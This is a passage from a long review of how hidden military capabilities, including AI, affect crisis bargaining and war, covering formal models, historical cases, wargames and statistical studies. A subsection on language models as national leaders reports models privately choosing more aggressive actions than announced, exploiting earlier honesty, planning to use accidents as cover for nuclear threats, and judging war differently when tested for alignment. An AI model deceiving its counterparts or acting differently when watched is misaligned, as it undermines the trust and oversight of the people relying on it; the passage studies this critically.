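A's leaders may know that their targeting system works but be unable to convince B, because they would make the same claim if A were weak. Bargaining theorists have mostly looked to costly signals for a solution. These are actions that a weak or unwilling state would lose too much by copying.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer if they later back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for dropping. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed tying hands in the 1950s, when the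 United States needed to convince others that it would go to war over its global interests.

Both signals work better for showing resolve than for showing capability. Suppose D holds a province that S might attack, and D has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost it 10. If D values the province at 100, it expects 50 from war, so it gains 50 if S leaves it alone. If D values the province at 300, it expects 170 from war and gains 130 if left alone. D would spend 90 to keep S away only in the second case, so S can infer from the spending that D places the higher value on the province.

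Suppose S knows that D values the province at 100 but not whether D's AI system works. D's chance of winning is 0.6 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't, so D expects 50 or 20 from war. Compared with war, being left alone is worth 50 more to a strong D and 80 more to a weak one, so a weak D would pay any sum that a strong D would pay to look strong.

A public threat may show that D would rather fight than back down, but not whether this is because D's system works or because D cares intensely about the province.

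Few real signals are pure examples of either kind. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a state's chance of winning. He adds two more kinds of signal. Installment costs, such as the cost of maintaining a nuclear base abroad, fall due in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are incurred upfront, but a state can recover them by carrying out its threat. These signals, too, mainly make a threat or promise believable. CSET likewise examined how governments could reveal their intentions when it applied costly signals to AI in a 2023 brief.

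A demonstration shows capability directly, but it may also reveal how to counter it. In the original targeting example, A expects 0.66 from war and B will concede at most 0.58. Suppose A stages a trial that makes B as confident as A that the system works. B also learns how to counter it, so a working system now gives A a 0.5 chance of victory instead of 0.8. A's overall chance of victory falls to 0.49, and B will concede at most 0.59. A deal is now possible, but any deal B would accept is worse for A than going to war with its secret intact. If the two states would split the gains from peace evenly, A should hold the trial only if a working system would still give it at least about a 0.69 chance of victory after B had adapted.

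### China's hidden army in Korea

In the autumn of 1950, an American-led United Nations force was advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop it from unifying Korea. China issued warnings through state media and through a diplomatic channel that Washington distrusted. American officials saw no sign that China was preparing for air raids or mobilising its economy, and concluded the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible. In late November, they believed at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops.

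China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid during the day, and any who had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to bring his troops home by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

The Chinese army in Korea was large enough that it might have deterred the Americans if they had known about it. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that China faced a dilemma, because evidence strong enough to make its threat believable would have exposed its troops to American air power and given Washington time to reinforce. A state in this position wants its rival to believe it is strong during bargaining, but to underestimate it if they go to war.

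In his model, the state with the secret, D, makes a demand. The other state, S, can accept, or it can refuse and decide whether to make extra preparations for war. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that D has a working AI weapon. With the weapon, D would beat an unprepared S with probability 0.8 and a prepared S with probability 0.55. Without it, D would win with probability 0.3 whether or not S had prepared. War costs each side 0.05, and preparing costs S another 0.05.

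In one equilibrium, a weak D demands 0.45. A strong D demands 0.65 half the time and copies the weak D's demand the other half. S refuses the high demand five times in six and prepares for war. It refuses the low demand one time in four and does not prepare.

A strong D gets 0.525 on average from either demand. If S accepts the low demand, D gets 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 it would expect from fighting even a prepared S. The low demand is worth making only because S might refuse it and fight unprepared, which would give D 0.75. So a strong state may hide its strength partly to lure its rival into a war.

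Slantchev finds that deception becomes less common as surprise becomes more valuable. If surprise raised D's chance of winning to 0.9, a strong D would imitate a weak one only a third of the time, because S would need less suspicion to prepare.

A rival's failure to send a costly signal therefore does not prove the rival is weak. Slantchev also points out that a state that has fooled its rival cannot treat the rival's confidence as a sign of strength, because the state's deception created that confidence. This may be another reason leaders so rarely lower their estimates of victory when an opponent stands firm.

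Slantchev acknowledges that his account of Korea leaves out the complicated politics in both capitals. By the time Mao decided to intervene, perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred the United States. If so, China gave up little by hiding its army, and the case is weaker evidence that states sacrifice a good chance of peace for surprise.

### States that simply showed their strength

David Lindsey (not the Lindsay who writes about military AI) doubts that strong states are usually unable to prove their strength. His *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) describes the siege of Munfordville, Kentucky, during the American Civil War. A Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison whose commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off one attack. Wilder refused to surrender on the enemy's word and asked to see their forces for himself. The Confederates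 agreed, and he surrendered after riding along their lines and counting their artillery.

Lindsey gives two other cases. At Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet officers captured from the failed relief force. In 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations. In the example based on Slantchev's model, a strong D that could prove its strength this way would demand 0.65 and get it for certain, so it would have no reason to pretend to be weak.

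These cases show that states can prove their capabilities without giving up much, but a handful of examples cannot show how often they can do so. Wilder's case was also an easy one, because he could see the guns and, since he was already surrounded, could do little with what he learned.

Lindsey's own model covers secrets that a rival could use if it learned them. He assumes that D can prove the truth at no cost, and finds that D may still stay silent so that S doesn't know where to defend. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that D has drones that could open a route through the mountains. With the drones, D wins with probability 0.9 if S guards the main road and 0.6 if S guards the mountains. Without them, D does best attacking along the road, where it wins with probability 0.4 if S guards the road and 0.6 if S does not.

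If D revealed whether it had the drones, it would get a settlement of 0.6 with them or 0.4 without them. But if war reduces each side's payoff by only 0.05, a D with the drones always fights in equilibrium. S guards the road three times in four, which makes war worth 0.775 to D. A D without the drones also fights one time in six, hoping that S has sent its troops to the mountains. Overestimating a rival can therefore also lead to war, because the defender may put its troops in the wrong place.

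In this model, war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. D has little reason to keep a secret that would barely help it, and S will offer enough to avoid the risk if surprise would be devastating. Lindsey also mentions the atomic bomb, which American officials considered demonstrating to Japan. They decided against it partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war near likely targets or massed its fighters against the bombers.

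### When revealing a secret pays

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long call a capability clandestine if it may not work at all once an enemy knows about it, such as an attack on a flaw in missile software. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could replace it and if the rival might struggle to counter it.

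In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. Revealing this capability was less risky because the United States had other ways to gather such intelligence and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. By contrast, the United States never advertised CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily.

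A state can lose much of a military advantage when its rival learns about it. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at finding Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter, and the Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret. Green and Long report that the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

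The Soviet response was slow and expensive. IUSSCAA's *SOSUS Contribution to the Economic Collapse of the Soviet Union* describes how Soviet designers cut the Delta IV submarine's noise to a third of its predecessor's. The new boats were 39 feet longer and 1,200 tons heavier. If Washington had revealed the secret itself to get better terms in a negotiation, its advantage would have shrunk as quieter submarines entered service. But that would have taken years, far longer than most crises last.

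A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. The evidence for the deception comes partly from one of its chief architects, who had a reason to describe it as a success.

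Allison and Herzog reply in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020) that revealing a capability also risks spreading the technology. Even a rival with no defence against a weapon might build its own. But Holmes warns in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

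Green and Long's conditions are about long rivalries. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a formal model from the Center for Strategic and International Studies to ask when a state should reveal secret technology during a crisis. It finds three situations:

- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon as a substitute for a direct show of force, if its rival has underestimated it.
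- A state facing an equally strong rival that is gambling on its backing down can reveal a weapon to make the rival reconsider.
- A state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal a weapon to compensate for the damage to its reputation.

A state that shows off new technology to make up for poor performance in war will have trouble impressing others, because they will know its motive. Jensen expects Russia, after its performance in Ukraine, to do this more than the United States does. NATO governments that share this expectation should be sceptical of Russian demonstrations.

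### Which signals could work for AI

Software makes Green and Long's second condition harder to meet. The Soviets needed years to build quieter submarines, but a government that learns of a flaw in its software may be able to fix it in days. The table applies the same questions to five ways a state might prove its AI-enabled power.

| Signal | What a weak state could fake | What a rival could copy or patch | When the information expires |
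|---|---|---|---|
| Public exercise | Autonomy, by using hidden human operators or rehearsed targets | Visible tactics, which it could meet with decoys or jamming | At the next major update, or once the rival adapts |
| Combat use | Its success rate, by picking weak enemies and publicising only successes | Captured equipment and observed tactics | Once enemies adapt, perhaps within weeks |
| Published evaluation | High scores, by choosing easy tests or training on the answers | Little from the scores, but nearly everything if the state releases the model | Within months, as better models appear |
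| Visible computing capacity | A military purpose for chips that serve civilian customers | Nothing to patch, though it could build more capacity itself | Within months, as sites grow |
| Inspection | The system on show, by swapping in a better one | Flaws that the inspectors find, and possibly the design | At the next update, unless inspections continue |

Combat is the hardest of these signals to fake, but a state cannot go to war whenever it needs to prove its capabilities. Computing capacity is the safest to reveal, because a rival cannot disable a data centre just by knowing its size, but it is weak evidence of fighting strength. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the broad abilities of general-purpose AI models make it cheap to convert civilian models to military use. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell why a state is building such models.

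Exercises and evaluations would be more convincing if the rival chose the test, as Wilder did at Munfordville. B could hide vehicles on its own territory and ask A to find them. A could not rehearse to hide a weak system, and it would not have to hand over its software. But B would learn which kinds of camouflage defeated the system and could use them in a war. To avoid this, A might deliberately miss some vehicles, which would make the test less convincing.

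Cyber capabilities may be easier to demonstrate than they used to be. A state with an AI system that regularly finds new flaws in a rival's software can reveal a few because it can replace them. One flaw would prove little, since a weak state could have bought it or found it by luck. A series of flaws in software the rival had chosen would be much better evidence, although the rival might respond by using AI to find and fix flaws in its own software first.

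In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) suggests that the United States hint at capabilities that do not yet exist, including in areas of science that people understand poorly. AI is one such area. The hints might deter a rival at first, but a rival that knows about this strategy has reason to discount honest hints too. Demonstrations can also be fabricated. Jensen describes social media accounts, probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party, that used commercial wargaming software to show a Chinese naval task force supporting attacks in the Red Sea.

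### Inspection and the US–China channel

Inspection should be the most reliable way to prove a secret capability in peacetime, but it may reveal too much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities that inspectors can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are intertwined and often work in the same way. Inspectors verifying limits on military AI would therefore have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. A government that allowed this might show a rival how to defeat its weapons and give away its companies' commercial advantages.

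Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They think companies would join for access to profitable markets and government resources. The cartel would help a rival identify military AI systems, but not judge how well they fight. A state could also hide military software by running it unmarked on civilian hardware, unless the cartel could detect it.

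In September 2026, the United States and China took a more modest step. Before President Xi's visit to the White House, American officials proposed a dialogue that would include a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". According to the Chinese account of the summit, the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and AI must stay under human control. In its own account, the United States announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

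In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements cannot be verified or enforced and would not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. These arrangements might reduce the risk that an accident escalates. If an American autonomous aircraft strayed into Chinese airspace, a quick message could help Beijing tell a malfunction from an attack.

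That message would be mostly about intentions, and Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. It would also reveal that the aircraft could malfunction, which gives Washington a reason to say as little as possible about the cause. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires a government to show what its systems can do when they work. They would barely change B's estimate of whether A's targeting system would succeed in a war.

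## Laboratory experiments and simulated crises

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what each player knows about the other, which nobody can do in a real crisis. They can also ask players what they believe about a rival after each move and pay them for accurate answers. Tingley and Wang (2010) did this with 96 undergraduates in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*.

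### Undergraduates playing for money

In their game, the first player can challenge the second or keep the status quo, which gives both players 0. If challenged, the second player can resist or give in. Giving in gives the second player −0.3 and the challenger 0.5. If the second player resists, the challenger must fight or back down. Backing down gives the second player 0.5 and the challenger −0.1 in one version of the game and −0.3 in the other. A fight gives each player 0.5 plus a private value, which is zero on average and often negative. Each player knows only their own value, and it affects only their own payoff, so the game models hidden resolve more than hidden strength.

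When the penalty for backing down is only 0.1, all players should issue a challenge, even those who don't intend to fight, so opponents learn nothing from a challenge. Players who would not fight should stay out when the penalty is 0.3, which makes a challenge a sign of resolve through the mechanism known as tying hands.

The students drew partly correct inferences from each other's moves. After a challenge, second players estimated the challenger's private value at 0.77 on average when backing down carried a large penalty (the true average was 0.75) and at 0.58 when the penalty was small (the true average was 0.45). But the students learned too little from most other moves. Second players who gave in had an average value of about −1.9, yet challengers estimated it at −1.36 in the large-penalty version and −1.19 in the small-penalty version. About a third of these estimates were exactly zero,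 as if giving in revealed nothing. When the second player resisted, challengers' estimates rose about three quarters as far as they should have.

Learning that slowly would not necessarily prevent a deal. In the targeting example, A's refusal should have raised B's estimate of the probability that the system works from 20 percent to 90 percent. If the estimate rose by only three quarters of that amount, it would reach about 73 percent, and B would concede up to 0.79, still more than the 0.66 that A required.

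The experiment is a better test of how people learn from a rival's actions than of whether hidden information causes war. Both versions hid the players' values, so there was no version with known values for comparison. The balance of power never shifted, so the experiment cannot show whether a commitment problem would have caused more fighting than hidden information did. Fighting was also not always wasteful, because a player with an average private value got as much from a fight as from the other side's surrender. If everyone had played as the theory predicts, about half the games in each version would have ended in a fight.

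Students playing alone also differ from governments, which decide in groups. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) varied group size, voting rules and payoffs, and also found that behaviour departed from the standard equilibrium.

### Security professionals facing an unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research centre in Washington, ran an experiment on hidden AI capabilities, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. In two crisis games in early 2023, 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups. One group knew how much AI the rival used and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other knew that the rival had military AI but not how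 the rival used it. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated the crisis whatever the players did.

Each player chose three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 to 6 by severity. At first, the average severity was about the same whether or not players knew about the rival's AI, but the choices were distributed differently. Players who knew picked the mildest grade 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Players who did not know picked grade 3 for 60 percent of their responses, compared with 36 percent among those who knew. CSIS interprets these mid-level responses as attempts to probe what the rival could do. The players who did not know also wanted more diplomacy, partly to clear up the uncertainty.

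The two groups differed more clearly after the rival launched large conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI responded with limited strikes. Players who did not know about it chose a significantly harsher but still non-nuclear response, arguing that escalating now would prevent something worse. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

This is direct evidence that ignorance of a rival's AI can make experienced people more aggressive, but it is thin. The 29 players discussed the crisis within their groups, so their decisions were not independent. The groups differed significantly on only one of several measures. Some of the players who lacked information may also have feared that the rival was ahead, while the informed players knew that it was not. Because no concession could have stopped the scripted rival, the game shows how ignorance affects the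 conduct of a war that has already begun, but not whether it would have started one.

### Teams with a secret cyberweapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities and military colleges in countries including the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team governed a nuclear-armed state facing an equal rival. The researchers randomly assigned whether a team had a secret cyberweapon that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether it learned from intelligence reports that the rival had such a weapon against it. In the first crisis, the rival seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

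| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It has a cyberweapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 11% |
| Only the rival has one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | 0% |

If the four groups were about the same size, the 21 percent is only about six teams and the 11 percent about three. The result for cyberweapon use is more reliable. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams whose rival had no cyberweapon used theirs, as did 92 percent of those whose rival had one.

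Teams that knew only of their own weakness became more careful. In the first crisis, 60 percent of their players said this weakness had made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, some because they doubted that the weapons would launch. Yet some vulnerable teams protected themselves by letting junior commanders or automated systems launch a retaliatory strike, which makes an accidental war more likely.

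Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in a secret weapon is more dangerous than uncertainty about one's own defences. They described the cyberweapon to players in almost the same hedged terms whether it belonged to their team or its rival, yet players trusted their own and played down the rival's. But players also read that their weapon had "a high probability of success", so relying on it was not obviously a mistake. Better evidence of overconfidence is that, in the second crisis, more than 30 percent of the teams without such a weapon included one in their plans.

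The cyberweapon made its owner stronger as well as more confident, and a stronger state holds out for better terms. No one played the rival in this game, so it could not offer any. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of strength would have required some games in which both sides knew about the weapon and a live opponent could respond. The pattern resembles Fey and Ramsay's example, in which the states that secretly hold a working weapon are the ones that attack.

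Results of this kind can also depend on the method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared survey experiments with an online wargame to see whether tailored nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. The surveys suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers now also run simulated crises in which language models make all the decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and each against itself, in 21 nuclear crises. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then privately chose what to do.

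The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time, though Gemini's matched only 50 percent of the time. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time when it chose mild actions, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Claude's announcements carried some information, unlike the uninformative claims in Fearon's model, because they were usually true when little was at stake. That early accuracy made its later deceptions more effective.

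Opponents also misjudged each other's resolve. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost every such game against the other models. It won 75 percent of games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

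The simulation was designed to create private information. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model had the information that this was an accident. Some models found incentives to misrepresent without being told to look for them. They saw an advantage in leaving the mistake uncorrected. Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it really was, and Claude noted that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

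Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or uses of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing. Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war, citing a seven-turn game between two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible. But mutual credibility was just as high between two copies of GPT-5.2, and their game ran the full 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per pairing is too few to show whether credibility speeds up a war.

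Some of this behaviour came from the instructions. In one scenario, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. The simulation also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model in that role started with that reputation. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a losing model had less to gain from compromise than a state does in the bargaining model of war.

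Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games produce data about language models, not about the human judgement that wargames exist to study. They suspect that the models escalate because they learned from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data. Payne agrees that models are useful for studying crises only if researchers first establish where the models reason as people do.

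So far the differences between models and people look large. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, whereas 9 percent of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' second crisis used any nuclear weapon. The two games had different rules, so the gap is not entirely due to the players. But Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

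### How models respond to the odds of victory

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design to test what makes a model more likely to choose war. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rate whether it would order an invasion, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). He wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, including the chance of victory, public support and expected deaths. This made 640 versions, and he ran each one 100 times.

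Raising the chance of a quick victory from 30 percent or less to 70 percent or more added about 23 points to the score, and strong public support added about 26. Heavy military or civilian casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. The same increase in the odds of victory added 31 points when public support was strong and 15 when it was not.

He then gave one scenario, modelled on a great power invading a neighbour that is leaving its sphere of influence, to four other models.

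| Model | Average score | Effect of high odds of victory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | +24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 |

The effect of the odds of victory varies across models, though Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent. It is large in one model and tiny in another, and in Claude Sonnet 3.5 better odds made an invasion less likely, which he thinks may mean that the model struggled with the scenario. Running each version 100 times measures a model's answer precisely but doesn't show how other models would answer, and the models tested are now old. A model may also give different answers about war when researchers are testing whether it behaves as it should (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026).

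Chupilkin's design also leaves out bargaining. The models could only invade or hold back, and they faced no rival that might concede more as the models' odds of winning improved.

The differences between models would still matter to a government that took advice from one. Governments A and B could agree that A had a 70 percent chance of victory, but A's willingness to fight might depend on which model its staff had consulted. If B did not know which model A had used, it could misjudge A's resolve even if it was sure of A's strength.

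## Statistical studies of hidden capabilities and the onset of war

Researchers who study real disputes avoid the small stakes and scripted rivals of an experiment, but they need a record of what each state was hiding. If a state kept its secret well, researchers may never find it. Information that was public at the time is easier to collect, but it was not private, because the rival could collect it too.

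Researchers also cannot treat the outbreak of a war as proof that both governments were optimistic, because optimism would then precede every war by definition and no evidence could count against the theory. They need evidence of what governments believed both before wars and during crises they settled. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that archives usually contain much less about the settled crises. Even a full archive may not reveal what leaders believed. After nearly a century of research, historians still disagreed about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a swift victory in the west.

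Most statistical studies therefore pick something observable that should accompany private information and test whether conflict is more common where it is present. They usually count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes never become wars.

### Equality of power as a stand-in

Reed argued that information gaps are widest when two states are about equally strong, and found that such pairs were more likely to come into conflict.

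One reason to expect hidden capabilities to be more dangerous between near-equals is that they change the odds of winning more. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and B does not know whether A's strength is 100 or, with a working AI system, 150. If B's strength is 100, A's chance of winning is either 0.50 or 0.60, a difference of 0.10. If B's strength is 1,000, A's chance is either 0.09 or 0.13, a difference of only 0.04. This difference is pH − pL in the disagreement condition, and the risk of war rises with it.

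But equally strong states may fight for other reasons. A rising state has to draw level with its rival before it can overtake it, so shifting power is also likely to create a commitment problem when the two are equal. Two equal states might know everything about each other and still be unable to predict who would win. Lindsey objects that Reed's proxy measures uncertainty, whereas the theory is about optimism. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, go further and call the balance of power an imprecise and theoretically inappropriate indicator even of uncertainty.

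Scholars disagree about whether evenly matched or unequal rivals face more uncertainty. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, reads bargaining theory as implying that unequal rivals do, the opposite of Reed's view. She used text-analysis software on 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the American intelligence agencies, and found that analysts saw evenly matched adversaries as at least as uncertain as unequal ones. This gives Reed's assumption some support, but the analysts also saw evenly matched adversaries as more threatening, and software may have trouble distinguishing doubt from alarm.

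### Secret allies

Secret alliances are a better proxy for hidden strength, because historians can often find treaties that were hidden from rivals at the time. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Bas and Schub counted 36 secret offensive or defensive alliances from 1815 to 1956, more than 20 percent of all offensive or defensive alliances in that period.

*Causes of War* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) describes a measure of optimism based on public and secret alliance treaties. Each state's strength comes from the Composite Index of National Capabilities, a standard index built from figures such as population, military spending and steel production. Each state is assumed to know its own strength and that of all its allies, including secret ones. It also knows its opponent's strength and public allies, but has to guess how much secret help the opponent might have. Each side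 then estimates its chance of winning, and the measure adds the two estimates together.

This measure depends on secret allied strength beyond what the opponent expected. Suppose A and B each have a public strength of 10, and each allows for 2 units of secret help on the other side. If a state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, the estimates are as follows.

| A's secret allies | B's secret allies | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Sum |
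|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

When neither side has a secret ally, both are slightly too pessimistic because each allows for help that the other doesn't have. When both have exactly the help that the other expects, their estimates add up to 1 and secrecy causes no disagreement. If war costs the two sides a total of 0.10, a deal is impossible only in the last row. Bas and Schub would also count the third row as mutual optimism, although a deal is possible there.

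Bas and Schub tested several statistical models of when disputes begin, controlling for the two states' relative power, distance apart, types of government and any alliance between them. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. In another comparison, raising the sum of the two states' estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood from 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

The first result is an increase of about 60 percent and the second an increase of about 20 percent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the measure of optimism. Conflict remains unlikely in both cases. A secret ally is neither necessary for a dispute nor close to sufficient, as bargaining theory would suggest, since most hidden advantages are too small to eliminate the bargaining range by themselves.

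The real effect may be larger than these figures, because the data leave out undiscovered secret alliances and public alliances with secret clauses. The study therefore counts some pairs as having no secret when they had one, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

### Whether the secret or the plan for war came first

A government that intends to attack has good reason to form a secret alliance. Its plan would then cause both the alliance and the war, even if the rival's ignorance of the alliance had no effect. Lindsey raises this objection and also applies it to Lai (2004), who found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised in secret. A state that does so may already have decided to fight.

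Bas and Schub's controls address part of this problem. For example, neighbours quarrel more than distant states do and may also sign more secret treaties, and the models control for distance. But none of the controls measures whether a government was planning a war. The result based on the sum of the estimates helps a little, because it depends on how much strength the secret ally added, not just on whether there was one. However, a government planning a larger war would look for a stronger ally, so war plans could also explain that result.

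A better test would use secret alliances that later became public. If conflict was more likely because the rival did not know about the treaty, the risk should have fallen once it found out. Publication should have made less difference if the cause was a plan to attack, unless publication gave the rival time to prepare.

Lindsey also points out that researchers cannot tell rational from irrational optimism by looking at secret alliances alone. A state with a secret ally may judge its chances correctly while its opponent underestimates it, or the ally may make the state overconfident. Researchers would have to check whether states with secret allies won about as often as the combined strength of state and ally implied.

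Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis. In October 1908, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had run for thirty years although the provinces formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia objected and looked to Russia for support. Bas and Schub argue that Serbia and Austria-Hungary expected different things of Germany, which made the crisis worse.

Chicago Policy Review wrongly describes Serbia as starting a war without knowing about Austria-Hungary's secret alliance with Germany. There was no war, and the two allies had published their treaty in 1888. Serbia and Russia could not know whether Germany would risk a European war over the Balkans. Germany made its position clear in March 1909, and first Russia and then Serbia gave way. The case fits the idea that a crisis ends once hidden information comes out, but it is poor evidence about hidden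 strength because the uncertainty was about Germany's resolve.

### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey's method does not require knowing either side's private information. He studied naval battles in the age of sail, when an admiral who disliked his chances could usually leave. Unlike a retreating army, which gives up territory, a retreating fleet gave up only a patch of sea that neither side wanted, and it could fight another day. Admirals therefore had little reason to accept battle at bad odds. When fleets did fight, it is unusually clear that both sides had turned down a retreat that would have lost them little.

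In his model, each admiral can fight or withdraw. A battle occurs if both fight, but not if both withdraw. If only one withdraws, the other gives chase, and his success depends largely on the wind. Each admiral can count the enemy's guns, but also knows things about his own fleet that the enemy does not.

Suppose one fleet visibly has fewer guns than its enemy. Its admiral will choose to fight only if he knows of a hidden advantage, such as better-trained crews, that makes up for the difference. The admiral with more guns understands this, but he may still seek battle because his opponent may have no such advantage, try to flee and be caught. So when both sides choose to fight, hidden advantages should offset visible ones, and the number of guns should not predict who wins. It should predict the winner when one side was forced to fight, because the fleet with fewer guns may then have no hidden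 advantage.

In 1690, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his council of war agreed unanimously to avoid a battle. The Queen ordered him to fight anyway. The French heavily defeated his fleet off Beachy Head, and a court martial acquitted him.

Lindsey collected 92 British battles between 1650 and 1833 in which each side had at least four ships. In 34, both sides chose to fight. In 20, one fleet caught another that was trying to escape. In the other 38, at least one side could not reasonably leave because it was protecting a convoy, was trapped or, like Torrington, was under orders.

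When only one side had a free choice, or one was chasing the other, the side that chose to fight made an average net gain of about 45 percent of the enemy's ships. In these battles, having an extra 10 percentage points of the total guns was associated with capturing or sinking about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's fleet. When both sides chose to fight, the same advantage in guns was associated with only about 1 percentage point more.

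The comparison addresses the alternative explanation that a count of guns is a bad measure of naval strength. A bad measure would have failed to predict the winner in both kinds of battle. The result is also evidence against the idea that outgunned admirals fought out of misplaced confidence, because in that case the fleets with more guns would have kept beating them.

The estimate of 1 point is imprecise, however, because it rests on only 34 battles of mutual choice, and the true figure could be several times larger. Lindsey later published the study as an article, whose abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), makes the more modest claim that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" when both sides could avoid battle.

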